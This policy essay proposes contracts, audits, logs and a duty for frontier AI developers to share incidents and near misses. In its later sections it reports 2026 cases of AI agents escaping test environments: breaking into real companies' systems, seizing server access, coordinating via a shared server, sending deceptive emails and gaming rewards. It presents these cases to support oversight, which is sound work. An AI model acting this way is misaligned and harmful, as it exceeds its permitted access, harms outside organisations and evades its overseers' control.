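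The figures also depend on whether a developer caught cheating keeps the gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI agents that submit proposals to an auditor, assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the gain as well as paying the penalty. On that assumption, a penalty of $200 million is enough at 20% detection, and $50 million at 50%. The assumption would suit a developer whose rivals could still stop a launch. If the product has been on sale for a year, the developer has already had most of the benefit, so the larger figures are safer.

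Delay, however, weakens deterrence. Five years passed between Eli Lilly setting up its secret team and the judgment against it. For a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a $250 million penalty due in five years is equivalent to about $155 million today. The manager who hid the incident may also have left by then.

Lowering the gain from a breach can deter it as well as raising the penalty. Part of that gain is lower legal exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes companies burying forensic findings so that nobody can use them to prove negligence, citing evidence from cyber insurance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better alongside safe harbours, which legally protect those who report. If such protection cut the gain from $50 million to $20 million, a penalty of just over $100 million would be enough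 to deter a breach, even if the chance of detection were only 20%.

A contract could also reward reporting. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) studies institutions that pool warnings of illicit activity, and argues that they under-report because more warnings bring more investigations and higher compliance costs. It proposes a credit against later penalties, with more credit for early, accurate warnings. AI developers could use something similar for faults that a rival can reproduce. Such a credit would be harder to apply to a vague near miss, since nobody may ever learn whether the warning was accurate.

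Finally, if the auditor investigates only the incidents that a developer reports, a developer that reports nothing faces no investigation. This makes *q* zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter concealment. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses the same problem for language models that explain their own decisions. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to the importance the model gives them, the model's best strategy is to claim that no factor mattered. A minimum rate of checks, regardless of what the model reports, fixes this.

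For developers, that means an auditor examines a random sample of the quarters in which they reported no incidents. If the auditor examines one in four of these quarters, and finds a hidden incident 80% of the time when looking, the detection rate is 20%, as in the example above. Reaching 50% would require examining five in eight.

### Signed statements and logs

The easiest improvement is to require developers to report even when they have had no incidents. Each quarter, a named senior officer could sign a certificate that either lists the developer's incidents or states that there were none. US law has similarly required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

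A certificate that a developer had no incidents in a quarter records who made that claim and when, though it doesn't prove the claim is true. If an incident later comes to light, the other developers can point to a false statement instead of arguing about a missing one. The officer may have signed in good faith because a manager three levels down concealed the incident. The certificate should therefore list the teams the officer asked, and those teams should sign it too.

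A tamper-evident log can provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty after the event. Each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so if somebody later alters or deletes an entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The developer could send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. This would reveal nothing about the log's contents, but would prevent the developer from rewriting the whole log undetected.

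Such a log can show that nobody changed the record after the deposit, but not that the record was complete, because a team might run a model on machines that don't write to the log. One remedy is to compare the logged jobs with the total computing power the company used, and ask about any gap. This would help most with large training runs and less with a model's escape from a test environment, which can use very little computing power.

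The cryptographic fingerprints used in tamper-evident logs are old technology, but covering a whole company with such logs is difficult. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues place logging across a developer's infrastructure at the highest of their four levels of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In January 2026 they thought that level might be ready in late 2027 if companies and funders soon invested heavily.

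### Outside auditors

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are useful here because Brundage and colleagues describe what an auditor would miss at each one. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Length and access | Ability to find something hidden | Cost | Readiness (January 2026 view) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; outside access to one system, some internal documents | Misses any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Available |
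| AAL-2 | Months at least; sample logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Finds negligence and gaps between policy and practice; misses long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years; all models, relevant staff and safety communications | Finds most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | Finds deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

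Audits at the two cheaper levels can catch carelessness, but a contract against hiding incidents also needs protection against deceit. An auditor at AAL-2 could tell whether a developer followed its own reporting procedure for the incidents in a sample. The audit would have to be at AAL-3 or above for a clean result to provide much evidence about incidents the developer had tried to keep out of the sample. Such an audit would cost several million dollars a year, which is small compared with a $50 million gain from hiding or a $250 million penalty. Confidentiality and staff time will probably be bigger obstacles than fees.

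Outside checking of AI developers was at an early stage in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which outsiders worked inside a developer. In March, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

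The OpenAI visit shows how far an investigation can fall short even when everyone knows an incident took place. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers worked on seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Charnock and colleagues add that the researchers had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to hand much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

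An auditor who sees only what the company passes on may also be looking at doctored evidence. Goyal and colleagues studied how to detect this, using 1,500 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). They trained a second network to judge whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different input. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive. For a separate task, measuring whether a model treated two groups equally, more queries and computing power mattered more than access. These were toy models, so the effect sizes may not carry over. But the result is a reason not to let a developer offer extra queries in place of inside access when the auditor's job is to detect cheating.

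Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments in which assessors have the same access as employees who do similar work. If a developer refuses a request for information, it should give its reasons. Under a contract, the auditor should also record each refusal and send the list to the other parties, because a refusal happens on a known date and is much easier to prove than a hidden incident.

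Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive details and leave the evaluator in charge of the rest. The parties to a contract could agree to publish less, since they only need the auditor to tell them and an arbitrator whether the developer kept its promise. That finding may contain no technical detail.

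Auditors' independence is a separate worry because developers normally choose and pay their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would require the money to come from elsewhere at AAL-3. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators also face political attacks over close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI. Rival developers could reduce their influence over auditors by paying into a common fund and drawing each company's auditor by lot.

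Illinois's SB 315 may soon require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its requirements. The same audit could cover a contract's reporting duties at little extra cost, if the developer lets the auditor use what it learns for both purposes.

### Insiders and regulators

Auditors start from records and hope to find an event. Employees may start from the event, because they were there.

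An incident becomes harder to hide as more employees know about it. If each employee who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 23% when five know and 64% when twenty know. Real employees influence each other, so the true figures would differ. Developers would find it easiest to hide small incidents that only one team saw.

A contract can raise the 5%if developers promise in it that no confidentiality agreement stops an employee from speaking to the auditor, that no one will face retaliation for doing so in good faith, and that a confirmed report earns a reward. Brundage and colleagues include whistleblower rewards in AAL-4, for disclosing theft or computing power missing from the accounts. A tip is only an allegation, and an angry employee may be wrong, but the auditor can use it to decide which logs to open.

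Public resignations are less useful as evidence of a breach. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a warning may move public opinion, but an arbitrator would need to know which incident the company failed to report and when.

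Developers' reports to regulators offer another check. If a developer reports an incident to a government but doesn't tell its rivals, the report can help prove the breach. The contract could require each developer to give the auditor a copy of every such report, so rivals wouldn't need to see the reports themselves.

This check finds only what the developer has told somebody, and it depends on what the law counts as an incident. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the definition covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI incident of 2026, didn't meet it. A search of California's files would therefore have found no mandatory report of the break-in. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust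 but Verify*, say that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Many countries have no files to search. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Government checkers can also lack independence. Officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer on bad terms with the White House might hesitate to report its most serious problems to the centre.

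Using the methods together raises the chance of detection, so a smaller penalty can deter a breach. If random audits find a hidden incident 20% of the time, insiders 25% and regulators' files 10%, and if the three are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 46%. The penalty needed to deter a $50 million gain then falls from $250 million with audits alone to about $109 million. In practice the methods aren't independent, because an event that three people saw and nobody logged may escape all of them. For events like that, the lower penalty would be too small.

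### Remedies

Low-powered sanctions for hiding an incident could take several forms.

The contract could fix damages in advance, such as $5 million for each week that a report is late. An arbitrator would then not have to estimate the loss caused by a missing warning, which may be impossible. But American courts enforce such a sum only if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss, and not if it is plainly a punishment.

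That rule conflicts with setting sums large enough to deter breach. Suppose hiding an incident gains a developer $50 million and costs its rivals about the same. If the chance of detection is 20%, the sum must exceed $250 million to deter the developer, which is about $200 million more than the rivals' loss. A court could well strike the clause down. English law has been more flexible since *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), under which courts consider whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. Developers that want large fixed sums might do better to choose English law, but raising the detection rate would be better still, because smaller sums would then be enough.

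Each developer could post a bond with a bank or other neutral party, which would pay it out on an arbitrator's order, so nobody would have to pursue a developer in breach for payment. A $250 million bond would cost a developer $12.5 million a year if it meant forgoing a 5% return. That is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it might prevent a small developer from joining. Forfeited money could fund safety research or compensate victims, but it shouldn't go to rivals, because that would give them a reason to make accusations. A court might still treat an oversized bond as a penalty.

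The group could penalise a developer that hid information by cutting off its access to some of what the other members share. This fits the offence and needs no court. Urgent warnings would have to continue, so the group would withhold useful but non-urgent benefits, such as shared test datasets or a vote on new standards. The loss might be too small to deter a leading company.

Expulsion is the strongest response available to a club, but the club can use it only once against a given company. Afterwards, the other members lose their right to inspect the company, and it no longer owes them reports. Expulsion also penalises a company only if membership is worth having. If large customers or insurers insisted on membership, the penalty could be severe, but it would also raise questions under competition law about rivals excluding a rival.

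The group could penalise a developer that broke its reporting duty by announcing the breach publicly. This would cost almost nothing, and it might hurt a company about to sell shares to the public more than a fine would. The announcement should name the duty and the dates but leave out the technical details, which might help attackers. The group should wait until a neutral party has ruled, since a false accusation could do lasting damage.

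**Arbitration** is one way to get that ruling. Arbitrators can be experts, can sit in private and can decide within weeks if the contract says so. More than 170 countries have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce foreign awards. But arbitrators have less power than courts to obtain evidence, especially from people outside the contract, and it took a court's powers to expose Lilly's secret team. The developers would have to agree in advance to give arbitrators access to their logs and staff.

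Developers could also agree on what an arbitrator should conclude from missing records. If a developer must keep logs and can't produce those for the second week of May, the arbitrator could presume that the missing logs recorded an incident unless the developer proves otherwise. Everyone would know that the developer should have the logs, so failing to produce them would again suggest that they were unfavourable, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's results. The presumption is harsh on a company whose server really did fail, so the contract should let it offer other evidence.

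A contract could apply several of these penalties in order of severity. A company would pay a modest fixed sum for a late report. For proven concealment, it would forfeit its bond and the breach would be made public. Expulsion would be reserved for a company that refused inspection altogether, since the others would already have lost most of their ability to inspect it.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

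Somebody has to choose the auditors, hold the bonds and appoint the arbitrators. The obvious candidate is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch or published a charter.

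The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release, with substantial funding mostly from industry. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

The proposed model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. Brokers largely govern themselves through it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and approves its rules. Almost any firm that sells securities to the American public has to belong. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and expulsion can put a firm out of business.

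FINRA also has good tools to keep firms from hiding events. Its Rule 4530 gives firms 30 days to report certain events, such as findings that they broke securities law, and requires quarterly statistics on customer complaints. Under Rule 8210 it can demand documents and sworn testimony, and it can bar people who refuse. Customers also complain directly to FINRA, so it may already have seen a complaint that a firm leaves out.

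The planned authority would have few of these advantages. An essay on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight as the features that separate a body like FINRA from the Frontier Model Forum. Judging by the September reports, the planned authority would lack all three, as the Forum does.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal involvement. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support in the Trump administration. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, says Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, reports that the White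 House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

Under the plan Li describes, the authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members thought the government's testing centre had too few resources for the job, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work.

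It was also undecided which developers would join. Li reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, unless their models reached a threshold that the authority has yet to define. If Meta stayed outside, the other developers would have no claim against it for hiding an incident.

The largest gap is in enforcement. Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's powers, and the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 describes the authority's planned standards as voluntary in *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. If the authority could write a reporting rule but couldn't inspect logs or order a payment, *q* and *P* would stay about the same.

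Critics object for different reasons. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Some in the industry fear a barrier to smaller and open-model developers. Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution that may not solve the problem.

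The shortlist for the authority's leadership includes Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, as a possible scientific adviser, though the working group had not approached everyone on its lists. METR has the right expertise, but it might also seek certification from the authority, and Barnes would presumably have to stay out of that decision.

Timing is also a problem, because the Accord's signatories will probably have to hire their outside evaluators before the authority can certify any. Companies will sign their first audit contracts on their own terms, which may be hard to change later.

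Contracts could supply some of what the law does not, though only for developers that choose to join. On joining, each developer could grant the authority the right to inspect its logs and interview its staff, post a bond, and agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. The authority would then have powers over its members similar to those under Rule 8210. But members could resign, and a developer with an incident to hide would have good reason to do so before the next inspection. The contract could therefore require a year's notice and, for two years after a member leaves, oblige it to preserve its logs, allow inspections and leave its bond in place.

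## A duty to share incidents and near misses

An inspector with full access to a developer's logs still needs to know which logged events the developer should have reported. In the summer of 2026, companies in similar positions answered that question differently. Anthropic published an account of break-ins by its models six days after finding them. Google learned of similar break-ins by its model at about the same time, but the public heard about them seven weeks later.

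### What the duty would require

For incidents, the contract could say the following:

1. A developer must report any event in which one of its models harms somebody outside the company, or gets into a system, account or network that it had no permission to use. This applies whether the model is in training, under test, in use by staff or on sale.
2. The developer first tells anyone whose systems the model entered. It then sends the report to a named security contact at every other member, and to the auditor.
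3. A first notice is due 72 hours after someone who runs or monitors the model records facts that fit the definition. If the same fault may be exposing other members at that moment, the limit is 24 hours. A full account is due within 60 days.
4. The first notice gives only facts: what the model reached and when, what kind of weakness let it through, which outside suppliers or software were involved, and what stopped it. The full account adds causes and repairs. Neither describes the model's size, training methods or test scores.
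5. Recipients may use the report to protect their own models, tests and systems, and for nothing else.
6. Members may not use a report against its sender, except to show that it was late or false.

An escape is an incident under this definition even if the model does no damage afterwards. A near miss is an event that would have become an incident if one more safeguard had failed, or if the model had used an available opening. Examples include a blocked attempt to reach the internet and a supposedly sealed test environment that somebody left connected to the internet, even if no model noticed the connection.

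The Forum's existing agreement offers a model for the fifth clause. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for what members share, such as improving safeguards, security monitoring and safety tests. One of them is "safety-specific model development", which includes making artificial training data to close known safety gaps. That use would be hard to police. Training that stops a model from straying during a long task may also make it better at long tasks, and an auditor could not easily tell which effect the developer wanted. Keeping commercially useful details out of the report, as the fourth clause does, is more reliable than checking how each reader used them.

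The sixth clause is weaker than it looks because a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so someone suing a developer over a break-in could still ask a court for the report. The US law on sharing cybersecurity information was written for clues about attackers and may not protect a company's account of its own model's behaviour. A developer can limit the risk by including in the first notice only facts that the victim will learn anyway.

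Publishing, reporting to a regulator and sharing threat intelligence resemble this duty but cannot replace it. Rivals eventually learn of an incident if a company publishes it, but the company has reasons to wait until its lawyers and press office are ready. A regulator may not pass a report on to other developers. Threat intelligence is information about outside attackers, such as the addresses and software they use, and a company can share it without admitting any failure of its own.

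The Forum's brief defines information sharing as a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange in many directions, and incident reporting as a formal notice about one event, sent to a public authority because a law, order or agreement requires it. The duty described here falls between the two. It is binding and applies when a specific event occurs, but the report goes to other developers. The Forum doesn't run such a scheme. Its slides for a government workshop two days later, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), state that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

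### The break-ins of 2026

The best-known incidents of 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests. In most of them, the developer asked a model to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text, an exercise called capture the flag. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do without them.

| Developer | Break-in | Developer found out | Public disclosure |
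|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three cases | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | 9 September |
| Meta | Not public in early August | Late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July | About 18 September |

OpenAI appears prompt in this table. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July staff linked the activity to a break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July, and told Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI (2026) published a first account in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. That was two days before a 72-hour deadline counted from 20 July would have expired.

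The technical report also describes earlier events. On 8 May an agent (a model working through a long task on its own) tried to reach the internet from a training environment and failed, which was a near miss. Around 26 May other agents succeeded, and an internal team noticed forbidden internet access. That was an incident, because the agents had reached a network OpenAI meant to keep them off. If the team wrote down what it saw, a notice would have been due around 29 May, six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in began.

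More warnings followed. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal server, and they traced this to agents. The responders took the server offline and tightened access. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

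The same 72-hour deadline is therefore either met or missed by more than seven weeks, depending on when the clock starts. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communications in early July. If the clock started only when senior people understood an event, a company with poor internal communication would get more time than a well-run one. The third clause avoids this by counting from the first record made by someone who runs or monitors the model.

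Other developers could have learned from a notice in late May that agents were leaving messages for each other on a shared server and using it to get online. Any rival with a similar server could then have checked it. By 8 July, rivals could also have copied OpenAI's first repairs, such as removing a shared login from new test jobs. It would also have been useful for them to know that those repairs didn't hold.

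OpenAI did tell JFrog, the maker of the server software, about the security flaw on 6 July. The software industry has a long-standing custom of reporting flaws privately to the maker. AI developers have no such custom for telling each other when a model starts doing something unexpected, perhaps because no single maker can fix the problem for everyone.

Details then came out in stages. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described an early August conference talk in which OpenAI researchers traced the incident back to May. The technical report was out by 26 August, when *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) covered it. That is about five weeks after OpenAI made the connection,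 so a 30-day limit for the full account would have been a little too short.

### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic started looking for incidents because of OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says staff began a review on 23 July, which covered 141,006 test runs, and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July Anthropic notified the affected organisations, though it could not immediately reach one of them. It also notified Irregular, the security firm whose test environment it had used.

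All three events were incidents. In one, Claude took login details from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the third, an experimental model had already broken in when it identified its target as real and stopped.

The models did not need to escape the test environment because it was connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude had been told that it wasn't. Other developers also used Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular considered the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a single issue and told all four companies in late July. However, Anthropic seems to have been the one to tell Irregular, since it says that neither company knew of the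 open connection before Anthropic's own review. The OpenAI breach in this group must also be separate from the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own test environment.

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July appears to have led, in about ten days, to the discovery of break-ins at several other companies. This is the best evidence that sharing incidents works. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed, so without the announcement they might have learned of the break-ins much later.

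But Anthropic's fourth incident shows a gap in the draft above, which would not have required Anthropic to report a break-in that nobody there had noticed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems through the same kind of misconfiguration, in a test by the same partner. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the July search missed this incident, and staff found it in August while collecting records for METR. If anyone had noticed it in January and warned the other developers, Irregular could have closed the connection before the break-ins of April and May.

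A duty to share only the incidents a company knows about can reward it for not looking. The contract therefore needs a seventh clause under which a developer that receives an incident notice must search its own records for the same fault and report the result within 14 days, even if it finds nothing. This would address part of the problem of hidden incidents. Anthropic's first search took two days and found three of the four incidents.

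In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after further tests suggested that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it carry on, and that it had been reckless. Anthropic said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. The facts in the July account proved more reliable than the explanation, which is a good reason to ask for facts within 72 hours and causes within 60 days. A developer should also be free to correct an honest early mistake without penalty.

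### Meta, Google and the British tests

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model got online during a test by Irregular and broke into another company. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that the model also changed that company's internal systems, so this was plainly an incident. *Meta agent hack* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the event after The Information broke the story. If Irregular told Meta in the last days of July, a notice to rivals would have been due in the first days of August, about when the press report appeared.

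On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with questions that readers still wanted answered (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked for a timeline with times, the date on which Meta notified the victim, an explanation of the misconfiguration, and an account of any earlier escapes. Those questions would make a good template for a full report. She also asked for complete transcripts and details of the model's training, which a company would be much less willing to give its competitors.

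Google's case comes closest to a near miss. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's system, and entered two others using publicly available login details. According to Google, the model stopped each time it identified the target as real and did no damage. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the model reportedly retrieved no information. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the events required public disclosure.

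Under the first clause these are three incidents, because the model entered systems it had no permission to use. A definition based on damage might support Google's view. The first clause is the better rule because entry can be established from logs, whereas the company that caused a break-in has an interest in judging the damage to be small.

Google notified the victims, so its silence mainly affected the public. An earlier notice would probably have helped rivals little, since they had already heard about the misconfiguration from Irregular or from Anthropic's post of 30 July. But they could have learned from it that a third developer's model had also gone after real targets, which would have made it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a quirk of Claude. Google could have satisfied the contract with a confidential notice, without issuing a press release.

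The contract must specify how to count incidents, as a further case shows. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave two models internet access. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents. A contract should require one report for each underlying fault, stating how many events it caused. Otherwise a developer that tests its models much more than others will look far worse because it finds more events.

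### The dispute over near misses

The Forum thinks near-miss reporting should stay voluntary. In its brief, it argues that broad or vague reporting duties produce so many reports that readers miss the serious ones, and that companies interpret vague terms differently. It also warns that people will share less if doing so exposes them to regulators, lawsuits or competitive harm.

The argument about volume is strong. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and a closer review by Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If every automatic flag counted as a near miss, Anthropic alone would have sent its rivals 2.3 million reports for each real incident.

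The argument about candour partly depends on who receives the report. The Forum mainly discusses reports to governments, which can fine a company. A rival can't impose fines, and the sixth clause would bar it from using the report in a dispute. But a rival can learn from the report what an unreleased model can do, and it would have more reason than a regulator to exploit that information.

The argument for making sharing compulsory is that competition will end voluntary sharing of near misses first. A break-in has a victim who may find out and complain, but the only witnesses to a near miss are often a few people on the developer's payroll. In the earlier model of withholding, suppose that a company loses 20 if the others find out that it hid an incident. If a hidden break-in comes to light half the time, the company's expected loss from hiding it is 10. If a hidden near miss comes to light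 one time in fifty, the expected loss is 0.4, and the company could gain more than that by avoiding a day of lawyers' time.

Economists have found the same problem in cybersecurity. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed in a 2003 model that companies can protect themselves more cheaply by sharing security information. In the model, companies share too little without some added incentive, because each is tempted to use what others send and contribute little itself.

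Events in 2026 partly support this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all signed the Forum's voluntary agreement more than a year earlier, and it covered flaws in models and dangerous autonomy. Yet Anthropic began its review in July because of a public announcement. Either Anthropic received no private warning about OpenAI's agents in May or June, or it received one and nobody searched as a result. The Forum's exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which.

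Developers do sometimes share near misses voluntarily, though they can be slow to do so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that models had used several misconfigurations in the company's test environments without compromising any outside system. It also reported that Anthropic had discarded three days of training in February after a model began gaming its rewards. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks and rewards a model could cheat.

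Rivals might have used that information in the spring. OpenAI's agents first tried to get online in May because OpenAI had accidentally given them tasks they couldn't complete without the internet. Training may also have unintentionally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, according to an OpenAI investigation reported by Axios. A specific account from Anthropic of how many tasks were broken, and what models learned from them, could have given OpenAI's staff a reason to check their own tasks. A general warning might have changed nothing, because OpenAI already knew that models cheat in training.

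A workable compromise would require each developer to send the other members a quarterly report of the events that led it to change a safeguard, repair a test environment or stop a training run. This would exclude false alarms, which don't lead to repairs. It would also exclude some useful warnings, including the failed attempt of 8 May if nobody responded to it, but developers could still report those voluntarily. An auditor could check each report against the developer's record of repairs. The rule might tempt staff to make repairs without recording them, but that would be risky in a large engineering team, where others need to know what has changed.

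### Aviation's answer

American aviation adopted near-miss reporting because one airline hadn't heard another's warning. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions and descended too early. The jet hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

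The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. It worried that pilots wouldn't confide in the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, send out urgent warnings and add reports to a public database. The system has received more than two million reports, with roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. Its ability to handle that volume weakens the argument that a flood of reports would bury the useful ones, at least where paid staff read and sort them.

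Pilots report partly because doing so can protect them from penalties. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but won't impose a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or violations that show a lack of competence. It excludes pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA also promises not to use the reports themselves as evidence, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

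AI developers would find parts of this hard to copy. The FAA can offer relief from a penalty because it can impose one, whereas a group of rivals can waive only the penalties in its own contract. Anonymity works for hundreds of thousands of pilots but would give little protection among six companies, whose engineers could often guess which model a report described. NASA also receives its reports from individuals. A contract could imitate that by letting a developer's engineers report near misses directly to a neutral body, so that a product manager couldn't hold the reports back.

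American aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. The European Union goes further with Regulation 376/2014, which requires pilots, controllers and others to report many events that endangered an aircraft without causing an accident, normally within 72 hours. It also protects people who report honest mistakes. The European rules show that an industry can operate under mandatory near-miss reporting, but because airlines in both regions are very safe, the comparison can't show whether it works better than voluntary reporting.

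### Rival security firms and information-sharing centres

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a closer match in one respect, because its members sell competing security products. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec founded it in 2014, and it became an independent non-profit in 2017. From the start, members had to supply at least 1,000 new samples of malicious software a day, not counting samples that had recently appeared on a well-known public site. The alliance later moved to a points system that also gives credit for context, such as how an attack works, but companies must still contribute to remain members.

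These firms share information about criminals, not about their own failures, and malicious software is easy to count. A quota for incidents would make no sense, because members could meet it only by having incidents. A quota for near misses makes more sense. Frontier developers run so many tests that a quarter with no near misses is hard to believe, so reporting none is stronger evidence of dishonesty or carelessness than reporting no incidents would be. The quota could be, for example, three written accounts per member each quarter. Members would probably choose their least embarrassing near misses, but an auditor could compare the accounts they submitted with their records of repairs.

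Information-sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are looser. In 1998, President Clinton encouraged industries to form them, and the next year banks started one that now has about 5,000 member firms. Centres typically mark each item with one of four colours to show how widely recipients may share it, from red for named people only to clear for anyone. AI developers could adopt that system unchanged for the fifth clause. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI.

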